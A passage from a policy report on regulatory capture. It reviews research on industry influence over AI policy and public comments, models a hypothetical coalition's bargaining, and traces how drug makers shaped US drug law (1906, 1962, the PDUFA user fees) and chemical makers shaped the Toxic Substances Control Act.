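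These numbers reflect the worries of a small group of informed outsiders. They do not measure how often each channel worked, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were concerned about the level of industry influence. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where training a model can cost a billion dollars.

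In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in the news. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, private meetings and direct involvement in rulemaking, and applied it to 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Among the most common were attempts to shape public debate and evasion or contested readings of existing law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles.

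The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The forum set was meant to contain examples of capture, so the 40% figure does not show how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure is not much more reliable, because a journalist can report a minister's speech far more easily than a phone call about a definition. News articles will therefore tend to overstate public argument and miss work on drafts.

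The categories also left room for judgement. Two people labelled each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they discussed it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms have. Some items on their list, such as "hyping technologies", would fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The list is most useful as a guide to where one might look for capture.

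### What happens to public comments

Comments on proposed rules leave a better record, because researchers can compare an agency's proposal with its final text. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, did this for more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses sent a larger share of the comments.

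A recent study of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) complicates that result. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used AI to split the proposed rules in 29 rulemakings into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched comments to each one. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. When obligations within the same rulemaking were compared, however, the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect. Most revisions concerned obligations that no commenter in the sample had mentioned.

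Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality arises earlier, in who has the resources to find and contest an obligation at all. This fits Yackee's evidence on private contacts, but Fan and Yao's data have a large gap. More than half of all comments to the EPA consisted only of attached files, which organisations often use, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 such comments for the rulemakings they studied. Some obligations that seem to have drawn no comment may have been discussed at length in an attachment they did not analyse.

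Commenters may also have aims beyond changing the text. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised groups sent huge comments that seemed designed to prepare for later lawsuits. Agencies also have legal reasons to acknowledge comments. In Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

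Businesses seem to cite surprisingly little published evidence in their comments on AI policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Compared with business comments of the same length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, 1.7 times as many. Tran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that businesses use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information.

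The finding is useful but has limits. A company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an agency may value those results more than a journal article. A company with access to officials could also share evidence with them privately. Tran and colleagues could not test whether any citation changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation. They also excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals.

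Governments also affect the mix of commenters. When Australia asked for comments on AI, individuals sent 161 submissions and firms sent 106. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that the proportions differed greatly across three countries, partly because of how each government had publicised its request. Coalitions may have an advantage over individuals and single firms. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that agencies respond especially to coalitions of diverse kinds of organisations. If so, an alliance of developers, hospitals and unions could be more persuasive than any of its members alone.

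### An invented coalition of three

The same diversity can limit what a coalition asks for. In an invented example, a developer, a hospital group and a nurses' union negotiate over five possible rules. The coalition supports a rule only if all three accept it, and each accepts any rule that leaves it no worse off than it would be with no rule. The table gives their gains and losses and the benefit to the public.

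| Proposed rule | Developer | Hospital group | Nurses' union | Public benefit | Do all accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results for AI models | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | Yes |
| Bar insurers from denying claims by AI | 0 | +3 | +2 | 3 | Yes |
| Audit hospitals' own AI | 0 | −3 | +1 | 6 | No |
| Give an agency the power to halt a model | −4 | +1 | +1 | 8 | No |
| Aid displaced workers outside the union | −1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | No |

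Only the first two rules pass. Together they bring 7 of the 26 available units of public benefit, and the three rules that fail would help the public most. Different numbers would change that share, but the coalition's procedure does not favour a rule for being good for the public, because each member looks only at its own column.

The outcome changes if the fallback is a harsher law, which the legislature will pass if the three cannot agree on the power to halt a model. Under that law, the developer would lose 6 and the other two would be unaffected. The developer would therefore accept the power to halt, under which it loses only 4. The public benefit would rise from 7 to 15. Audits of the hospitals' AI would still fail, because the harsher law would not affect the hospital group.

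Sincere concern can also lead a member to accept a rule that costs it something. Let *u* be a member's own gain or loss from a rule, *B* the public benefit, and *w* the weight that the member gives to the public benefit. With no law as the fallback, the member accepts the rule if

*u* + *wB* ≥ 0

In the table, *w* is zero. If *w* is 0.2 for the developer and the hospital group, the aid for displaced workers passes, since −1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0. If *w* is 0.5, all five rules pass. The hospital group, for instance, would accept audits of its own AI because −3 + 0.5 × 6 = 0. A coalition of AI adopters can support strong rules if its members care enough about the public, but they must care most to accept the rules that harm them most.

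How legislators offer the rules also matters. If they combined the first three in a single package and refused to split it, the hospital group would gain 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 and accept the audits. But it would gain 4 from the first two rules alone, so the package would pass only if the group believed that the legislators would otherwise pass nothing.

### Four predictions

If members' interests affect rules in roughly this way, a mixed coalition should cover four kinds of risk least, and a single risk can be of more than one kind.

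1. *Risks from members' own use of AI.* A member pays for any rule on its own conduct and can block that rule inside the coalition, as the hospital group did with audits. Rules on outsiders' conduct, such as that of insurers, are easier to agree on.
2. *Risks borne by people outside the coalition.* In the example, no member gained from aid to workers outside the union, so nobody had a reason to bargain for it. Outsiders' problems may also go unnoticed. Casper and colleagues point out that AI researchers come from a narrow range of backgrounds, and that Western discussions of fairness can overlook divisions of caste, religion and language in India.
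3. *Risks that are slow or hard to trace.* The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest, because each person would benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Someone who loses a little to a biased system has small reason to organise, and someone who never learns of the loss has none. Evidence is scarcer too. Casper and colleagues note that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, while subtler biases remain.
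4. *Risks whose remedy is to stop or delay a product.* A developer can publish test results and keep selling, but a halt costs it revenue for as long as it lasts. Deployers that have come to rely on the product may object as well.

Each prediction could be wrong. If a coalition obtained strict audits of its own members' AI when no harsher law was in prospect, that would be evidence against the first. If a developer asked for an agency with the power to halt its models, and did not try to weaken that power in committee, that would be evidence against the fourth.

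The predicted gaps would not be enough to show that the coalition was responsible, however. Legislators often neglect slow harms even without industry pressure, and courts may object to a broad power to halt products. A better test would compare the text before and after the coalition got involved, or compare how the law treats two similar uses of AI when only one is a member's. If a law regulated insurers' software but exempted hospital software that made the same errors, the difficulty of measuring those errors could not explain the difference.

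## What happened when drug makers helped to write drug law?

American drug law has a long enough history to test these predictions, and three statutes matter most. Some companies backed the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 to get ahead of competitors. Drug makers fought much of the 1962 drug amendments, and the industry negotiated the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 with its regulator.

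### Whiskey, ketchup and the 1906 Act

The 1906 Act banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate trade. It did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it, but it did require labels to list alcohol, opium, cocaine and certain other drugs if the medicine contained them.

Popular accounts credit the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act to campaigning journalists, women's clubs and Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture. Donna Wood, in a 1985 article on business support for the Act, argued that many firms also wanted a federal law to use against their competitors. Clayton Coppin and Jack High, in *The Politics of Purity* (1999), added that Wiley needed allies to enlarge his bureau and found them among firms whose products he preferred.

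Whiskey is the clearest case. Distillers of straight whiskey aged it in barrels for years, while firms called rectifiers mixed whiskey with cheap neutral spirit and sold the mixture for less. Straight-whiskey distillers such as Edmund Taylor of Kentucky supported Wiley, who held that only their product should be called whiskey. The government at first agreed and told rectifiers to label many of their products as imitations or compounds. But in 1909 President Taft decided that rectifiers could use the word "whiskey" if they disclosed that the product was a blend.

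H. J. Heinz had a similar interest in Wiley's campaign against the sodium benzoate in cheaper brands of ketchup. The company had learned to make ketchup without preservatives and charged more for it, so it gained from the campaign. A scientific board then found small amounts of benzoate harmless, and the government allowed it as long as the label listed it.

Established drug firms, which sold medicines of known composition to doctors and pharmacists, had little to fear from the Act's purity standards. The makers of secret-formula "patent medicines" had more to lose and fought the bill. Even they could keep promising cures, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could do. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud.

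Parents who learned from a label that a soothing syrup contained opium benefited from the Act, regardless of the distillers' motives. The firms that backed the Act also had less lasting success than their support might suggest, because the whiskey and benzoate rulings both went against them within a few years.

### From prices to proof in 1962

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the high price of medicines. His 1961 bill would have required a company to license a patented drug to competitors after three years, for a royalty of at most 8%. It would also have required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The 1938 law still in force required them to show only that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time.

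The Senate Judiciary Committee removed the patent provisions after its patents subcommittee advised against them. The journalist Richard Harris describes in *The Real Voice* (1964) how, in June 1962, committee staff and administration officials met lawyers for the drug makers' association without inviting Kefauver and weakened much of what was left of the bill.

A month later the press reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress quickly strengthened the bill but did not restore the patent provisions. The resulting law required explicit FDA approval before a drug could be sold and "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that it worked.

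After the thalidomide scandal broke in July, the companies could no longer expect a weak law or none if talks failed. But a scandal about birth defects gave senators no new reason to act on prices, so the industry kept what it had won there. It had won partly because many senators thought weaker patents would discourage research and the Kennedy administration had not pressed for the licensing plan.

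### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The stronger law also lengthened reviews. By the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). The agency blamed a shortage of reviewers and estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million.

Charging companies for reviews was an old idea, and accounts differ on who resisted it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had wanted fees for more than 20 years and that companies opposed them, fearing the money would go to the Treasury instead of drug review. In *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history published by the FDA, Woodcock and Junod write that the agency itself rejected fees from the 1950s until at least 1983. FDA officials argued that reviews mainly benefited the public and that companies would pass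 the cost on to patients. Woodcock and Junod cite the agency's own studies and letters, so their account is probably the better guide to those decades.

In 1992 drug companies and the FDA agreed that the companies would pay the agency, which would use the money to meet deadlines. Patient groups that wanted faster access to treatments supported the deal, as did members of Congress who worried that European countries were approving drugs sooner.

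A company pays the FDA a fee when it submits an application, and the FDA then has a target time for reviewing it. In 1993 the fee was about $100,000, with exceptions for small businesses and for drugs for rare diseases, and companies also paid annual fees on their factories and products. The FDA promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications, for drugs that could offer a significant advance, within six. It can still refuse a drug, as long as it decides in time, but missing its goals puts the next round of fees at risk.

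Companies also wanted assurance that Congress would not cut the FDA's budget by the amount they paid in fees. The law therefore let the agency collect fees only if Congress kept funding both drug review and the FDA as a whole at their earlier levels, adjusted for inflation. Neither condition protected the budget for monitoring drugs already on sale.

The deadlines are in two letters that the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, sent to committee chairs in September 1992, and the statute only refers to those letters. The fees expire every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate a new letter. Congress can change the deal, but if it fails to pass a renewal in time, the FDA loses the fees, which by 2008 paid for about half of the $680 million that the agency spent on new drug reviews. Legislators therefore have a strong reason to accept what the FDA and the industry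 have negotiated.

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (2005) that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws, with most of the effect coming in the first five years.

Tax money might have achieved much the same. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the drug review centre grew from 1,408 staff in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000. At that rate, the 372 extra staff would shorten a review by about a year, roughly the improvement that occurred. Congress could have funded them without including the industry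 in negotiations, but had declined to do so for years.

Critics think drug makers' involvement has changed the FDA. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told the watchdog group POGO that fees from drug makers had "tilted the agency more towards protecting the interests of industry". Kessler, who helped to set up the fees, said that "on balance, the FDA is stronger" for having them, though he warned of "subtle biases". Similar doubts arise about evaluators paid by AI companies.

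### Monitoring after approval

A trial of a few thousand patients can miss a side effect that occurs once in 10,000, so some dangers appear only after a drug goes on sale. But the first two fee laws, passed in 1992 and 1997, barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Companies had agreed to pay for faster reviews, and one can reasonably argue that taxpayers should fund the rest of the agency's work. Congress, however, did little to make up the difference. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* found that even appropriations for new drug review had stayed roughly flat, after inflation, since the fees began.

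The 2002 renewal relaxed this restriction in its section on *Prescription Drug User Fees*, which let the FDA spend fees on safety information for up to three years after approval, for drugs approved after 1 October 2002. PharmaVoice (2002), a trade magazine, put the funding for this at $70 million over five years, enough, together with other changes, to double the number of safety officers.

The limits of that window became apparent in September 2004, when Merck withdrew its arthritis painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had launched Vioxx in 1999, and because the FDA had approved it before October 2002, the agency could not use fees to monitor it. Even if the three-year window had covered older drugs, it would have ended for Vioxx more than two years before the withdrawal.

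The problem was legal power as well as money. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on another painkiller. The FDA could not order Merck to change the label, so it negotiated with the company over a warning until April 2002. More safety officers might have pressed the matter harder, but they still could not have ordered the change.

Vioxx led to Senate hearings and helped make drug safety central to the next renewal. *User Fees Would Fund Safety Oversight Throughout Product Life Cycles*, an article in the trade publication *The Pink Sheet*, reported that the proposal followed the FDA's conclusion that problems can emerge well after a drug's launch. The 2007 law removed the three-year limit and added $225 million in fees for safety over five years. It also let the FDA use fees to enforce new requirements for post-approval studies, label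 changes and risk-management plans.

In 2007 the industry thus agreed to pay for the monitoring that its fees had not covered in 1992. The bar on using fees for this purpose lasted ten years in full and another five in part, and it ended completely only after a widely used drug had harmed many people. Congress shares the blame, since it could have funded the monitoring itself at any time.

### The renewal due in 2027

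The current fee law, the seventh, expires on 30 September 2027, and negotiations over its successor are largely complete. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, six of them on safety after approval, and three meetings with patient groups and other stakeholders over about the same period. According to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, the full agreement took 127 negotiating sessions.

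The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that run a drug's first human trial overseas. BioCentury (2026) reported in April that negotiators had replaced this with a $2 million fee reduction for companies that run it in the United States. The industry won this change, but the provision concerns where research takes place and has little to do with patients' safety.

The FDA published the proposed letter on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the letter would let the agency extend a review deadline once, at its discretion. The main review-time goals would not change, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to renew the law well before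 it expires and praised two new kinds of meeting where companies and the FDA could settle manufacturing problems.

The FDA must now consider the comments, make any revisions and send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, as Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains. A senior FDA official has said the midterm election results are unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

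### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the book on regulatory capture cited earlier, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs approved under the fee laws. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drug evaluation, rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said, as quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

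The FDA also found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

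The corrected gap is still threefold, but the percentages work out to only about 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Under the fee laws, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after Congress shortened the deadline in 1997. That shift is hard to explain except by the deadlines.

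They then followed 337 drugs after approval. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. This may be because reviewers short of time gave too little attention to final details, such as label warnings. If so, the proposed one-time extension could help, provided reviewers feel free to use it.

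Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result as well in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and argued that Carpenter and colleagues had left out other factors that could explain the link. After correcting the data and including those factors, they found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so he had a stake in the outcome, though that does not make the objection wrong. A drug with uncertain risks may reach the deadline because it takes longer to review, and it would then be riskier than average even if nobody had rushed the review.

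*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared drugs approved before and after the fee laws and found no statistically significant difference in the share that companies or the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. This is reassuring, but withdrawals are rare, so a modest increase would be hard to detect. Counting withdrawals also misses drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

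The two comparisons can both be right, because Berndt's covers the whole bargain, including the added staff, while Carpenter's covers only the deadlines. Suppose that 6 of 100 drugs proved dangerous before the fee laws and 6 of 100 did afterwards. If 30 of the later drugs were approved near a deadline and 4 of those were dangerous, the rate near deadlines is 13%, against 3% for the other 70. Extra reviewers might have made most approvals safer while deadlines made some less safe, or the riskiest drugs might simply have taken longest.

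Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. They called the second figure an "extreme upper bound" because they had attributed every safety withdrawal to the fee laws and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

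Vioxx casts doubt on that bound. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They assumed that 44% of such cases were fatal, which implies about 38,700 deaths even at the lower figure. Even if Vioxx accounted for all of Philipson's 56,000 lost years, each person who died would have lost less than a year and a half of life. The gap arises largely because Philipson and colleagues relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which capture only a fraction of the harm. However, another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate as a mathematical model. The agency also might have approved Vioxx even without fees or deadlines.

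The gain in speed is therefore well established, but the effect on safety is less certain. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs and may have made some approvals worse, though nobody has shown that the fee laws made new drugs more dangerous overall.

### The four predictions and the drug record

The prediction that coalitions neglect slow or hard-to-trace risks fits this case best. The fee laws paid for the FDA work that companies could see and value, but not for the monitoring that might have caught rare side effects years later. Congress was partly responsible, but the text of the bargain itself prohibited spending fees on that monitoring.

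There is also some support for the prediction about people outside the coalition. Patients who paid high prices had no part in the meetings that reshaped the 1962 bill, and it lost the patent provisions that would have helped them. In 1992 patient groups belonged to the coalition and got the faster access they wanted. People whom an approved drug would harm years later could not organise, because they did not yet know they would be harmed.

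The prediction about rules that stop or delay a product is half right. Drug makers did pay to reduce delay. But the fee laws didn't weaken the FDA's power to refuse a drug, which is as strong a power to stop a product as most regulators have, and the FDA used the companies' money to hire more people to exercise it.

The prediction that members escape rules on their own conduct fits the food and whiskey firms of 1906, whose preferred rules mainly burdened competitors, but not later drug law, which places its strictest duties on drug makers. Drug makers did not volunteer for those duties. After thalidomide, Congress required them to prove that their drugs worked, and by 1992 a company that refused to bargain would still have needed the FDA's approval and would have waited longer for it.

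## What happened when chemical makers helped to write chemical law?

A drug company has to convince the FDA that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals in the United States, instead let chemicals already on the market stay in use unless the EPA could show that they posed an unreasonable risk. In 2016, with the chemical industry's support, Congress gave the EPA stronger powers and in exchange limited states' power to regulate chemicals.

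### The law of 1976

Congress began debating a chemicals law in 1971. Industry and environmental groups both opposed the early bills, and a long stalemate followed, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. Chemical makers particularly disliked proposals that would have required them to test a product or win approval for it before selling it. By 1976 many of them doubted that waiting would bring a more lenient bill, and Congress, about to adjourn in an election year, settled on a compromise. President Gerald Ford, in his *Statement on Signing the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), listed the chemical industry among the contributors to the bill, along with labour, consumer and environmental groups. He promised to administer the law without "overburdening" the regulator or the companies.

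The Act required a company to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, so the agency could object. The roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce needed no new review. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, calls these chemicals "grandfathered" in its own history, *ACC and the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

Nobody had to test the old chemicals either. The historian Angela Creager recounts in *To Test or Not to Test* that the Act's advocates had pointed to new, rapid laboratory tests for genetic damage as a way to screen for carcinogens, but the Act did not require even those. The Act did require the EPA to protect confidential business information, and companies routinely used this protection to keep health data from the public.

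The EPA could order a company to test an old chemical only after showing grounds for concern, which was hard to do without data. In about three decades, the agency required tests on some 200 old chemicals. At that pace, testing the whole list would have taken more than 9,000 years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2009) that the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976.

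To restrict a chemical, the agency had to weigh the health benefits against the economic cost and then choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. Missing evidence made a restriction harder to justify, so producers had a reason not to study their own products. The Act also favoured old chemicals over their possible replacements, since a new and safer solvent faced a review that the old one had escaped. Large producers invent new chemicals too, so at best this both helped and hurt them.

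### Asbestos and the burden of proof

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because scientists had agreed since the 1960s that it causes cancer. The agency announced its plans in 1979 and banned almost all uses in July 1989. Producers challenged the ban within weeks. The Asbestos Information Association's *Asbestos Industry Files Petition to Review EPA Ban* (1989) called the decision "unfounded". In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

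As Rothschild (2023) explains in *Unreasonable Risk*, a legal history of the episode, the court objected that the EPA had left many health benefits out of its figures and had compared the ban only with doing nothing. The Act required the agency to show that milder measures would not be enough. Some invented numbers show why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a ban costs $400 million and saves 200 lives, while a limit on exposure costs $50 million and saves 150. Compared with doing nothing, the ban costs $2 million for each life saved. Compared with the exposure limit, it costs $350 million more and saves 50 more lives, or $7 million for each additional life.

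The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the Act for the next quarter century. Officials, environmental groups and members of Congress blamed the law. They reasoned that if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record could not justify a ban on asbestos, the EPA could not justify banning any chemical.

Rothschild disputes this account using internal EPA records. She found that most of the delay came from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which held up the ban after extensive lobbying by the asbestos industry and made the EPA refer asbestos to the workplace safety agency instead. The EPA also weakened its own case by ignoring risks to the general population, excluding some known harms and assuming that protective equipment would shield workers. Its officials refused to put a monetary value on the lives they did count. Rothschild argues that the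 benefits would have exceeded the costs if they had used the standard values of the time.

Her evidence makes it hard to blame the statute alone, but the burden of proof still mattered. The gaps in the EPA's analysis counted against the ban because the EPA had to justify it. If the Act had required producers to show that the value of asbestos outweighed its harm, the same gaps would have counted against the producers. Rothschild would have preferred such a rule, which the European Union adopted in its chemicals law.

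### The bargain of 2016

With the EPA largely inactive, states passed their own laws. By the 2010s, 38 states had at least one statute on toxic chemicals, and Rothschild cites a count of more than 1,100 state laws in all. Manufacturers could not easily make a different product for each state, so the strictest state often set the standard for the rest. After Maine restricted bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics ingredient that interferes with hormones, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all its products. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) lists new European rules as another pressure for reform.

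Before these state laws, chemical makers that blocked a federal bill faced little regulation beyond a weak federal law. Now they would face the state rules as well. The American Chemistry Council began to press for a national law that would replace what its president called "ill-conceived" state rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), a campaign group that wanted a stricter law, calculated that the Council spent $11 million in 2014 to influence policy.

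In 2010, Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey proposed a bill requiring companies to show that their chemicals were safe. The industry opposed it and its successors. Senator Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, had supported these bills, according to E&E News in *Perplexing longtime allies, son of legendary environmentalist defends negotiations with chemicals industry*. He then worked with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, on a compromise that the Council could accept.

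In March 2015, just before a Senate hearing on the compromise, Hearst Newspapers examined a Word file of the draft that Udall's office had circulated. The file's properties listed the American Chemistry Council as the "company" of origin, according to SEJ's *Questions Raised on Authorship of Chemicals Bill* (2015). Senator Barbara Boxer of California, who had a competing bill, said the industry appeared to be writing the law, as The Nation reported in *Did the Chemical Industry Write Its Own Oversight Legislation?*. The Council denied it. Udall's spokeswoman said the document originated in the senator's office, which shared it with several interested parties, and that someone at the Council had probably saved the file and sent it back.

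A file property may show whose software someone used, but not who chose the wording of a clause. Even by the sponsor's account, the Council had seen the draft and returned a copy before the hearing. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free staff work, we would expect this kind of exchange, whoever typed the first version.

Changes in the text are better evidence than the file data. An early industry-backed draft would have barred new state restrictions on a high-priority chemical as soon as the EPA began studying it. Because a study can take years, the chemical could have gone that long without new state or federal limits. Eight state attorneys general, nurses' groups and the United Steelworkers opposed the bill. Boxer called it worse than the law it would replace.

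The sponsors then made concessions. Under the final Act, states have up to a year and a half after the EPA names a chemical for study to pass their own restrictions. Those restrictions apply until the agency makes a final decision. State restrictions in place before 22 April 2016 remain in force. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that chemical makers, the National Association of Manufacturers, and a number of environmental and health groups backed the final bill.

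| Question | 1976 Act | 2016 Act |
|---|---|---|
| How does the EPA decide whether a risk is unreasonable? | It weighs health against cost | It considers only health and the environment |
| How strict must a restriction be? | The "least burdensome" that gives adequate protection | Strict enough to end the unreasonable risk, with cost considered in choosing the method |
| May states restrict a use that the EPA has studied and found acceptable? | Yes | No |

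The Act also ended the trial-like procedure that had slowed the asbestos rule, and it set deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States.

In a concession to industry, the law bars states from restricting a use of a chemical if the EPA finds that the use poses no unreasonable risk, even when the agency considers the chemical highly dangerous in other uses. A careless federal review can therefore leave people worse off than no review. Rothschild argues that this soon became a real danger, because the first Trump administration ignored exposures that other laws covered and understated some health effects. She thinks Democrats made a poor trade when they gave up state powers in exchange for removing cost from the risk decision, because the asbestos ban had failed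 mainly for other reasons.

The 2016 Act, as written, is a stronger federal law than the one it amended, and it corrected real defects. But its value to the public depends heavily on how well the EPA carries it out, and the GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its review deadlines since 2016. A similar trade of federal duties for limits on state law has since become central to American AI bills.

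### Companies that buy chemicals

Toymakers, retailers and cleaning-products firms use chemicals without making them, much as a deployer uses someone else's AI model. If a toy contains something harmful, parents blame the toymaker, which may not know what its suppliers put in the plastic. A law requiring producers to test and disclose their chemicals would give the toymaker that information, largely at the producers' expense.

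Some of these companies asked for more than the producers wanted. Seventh Generation, which sells plant-based cleaning products, campaigned for Lautenberg's approach. Without waiting for a law, Walmart began pressing its suppliers in 2013 to remove about ten hazardous chemicals from household and personal-care goods. The Union of Concerned Scientists made a business case for reform in *Bad Chemistry* (2015).

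Strict rules cost these firms little. Seventh Generation, for example, already avoided many of the chemicals in question, so a tougher law would have cost its competitors a good deal more. Its concern may still have been sincere, but its support is weaker evidence of public spirit than a chemical producer's would have been. Buyers also have most reason to worry about what ends up in the product. Pollution around the factory that makes the chemical rarely damages a shop's reputation, so buyers' demands are likely to cover that risk less well.

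Other users sided with the producers. The North American fragrance industry, which blends chemicals into perfumes and detergents, praised the Senate bill in 2015 for reasserting federal control. Its members faced the same mix of state laws as their suppliers. Users' support for strict rules thus seems to have depended on who would pay for them.

### Attempts to amend the law in 2025 and 2026

Congress has been reconsidering the Act since January 2025. The American Chemistry Council, which wants the Act changed, counts five hearings and three bills. A draft bill that House Republicans released in January 2026 would speed the approval of new chemicals and narrow the health and environmental concerns the EPA could raise about them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). It would also give the agency more explicit directions for evaluating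 and controlling existing chemicals, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. When the law firm wrote, the appeals court that had rejected the asbestos ban was considering two cases that could affect the same powers.

Senate Republicans followed in February with a draft focused on new chemicals. Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined", Borst (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*. At a March hearing, industry representatives and Republicans called the existing reviews burdensome. Democrats replied that the EPA lacked the staff for any overhaul, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026).

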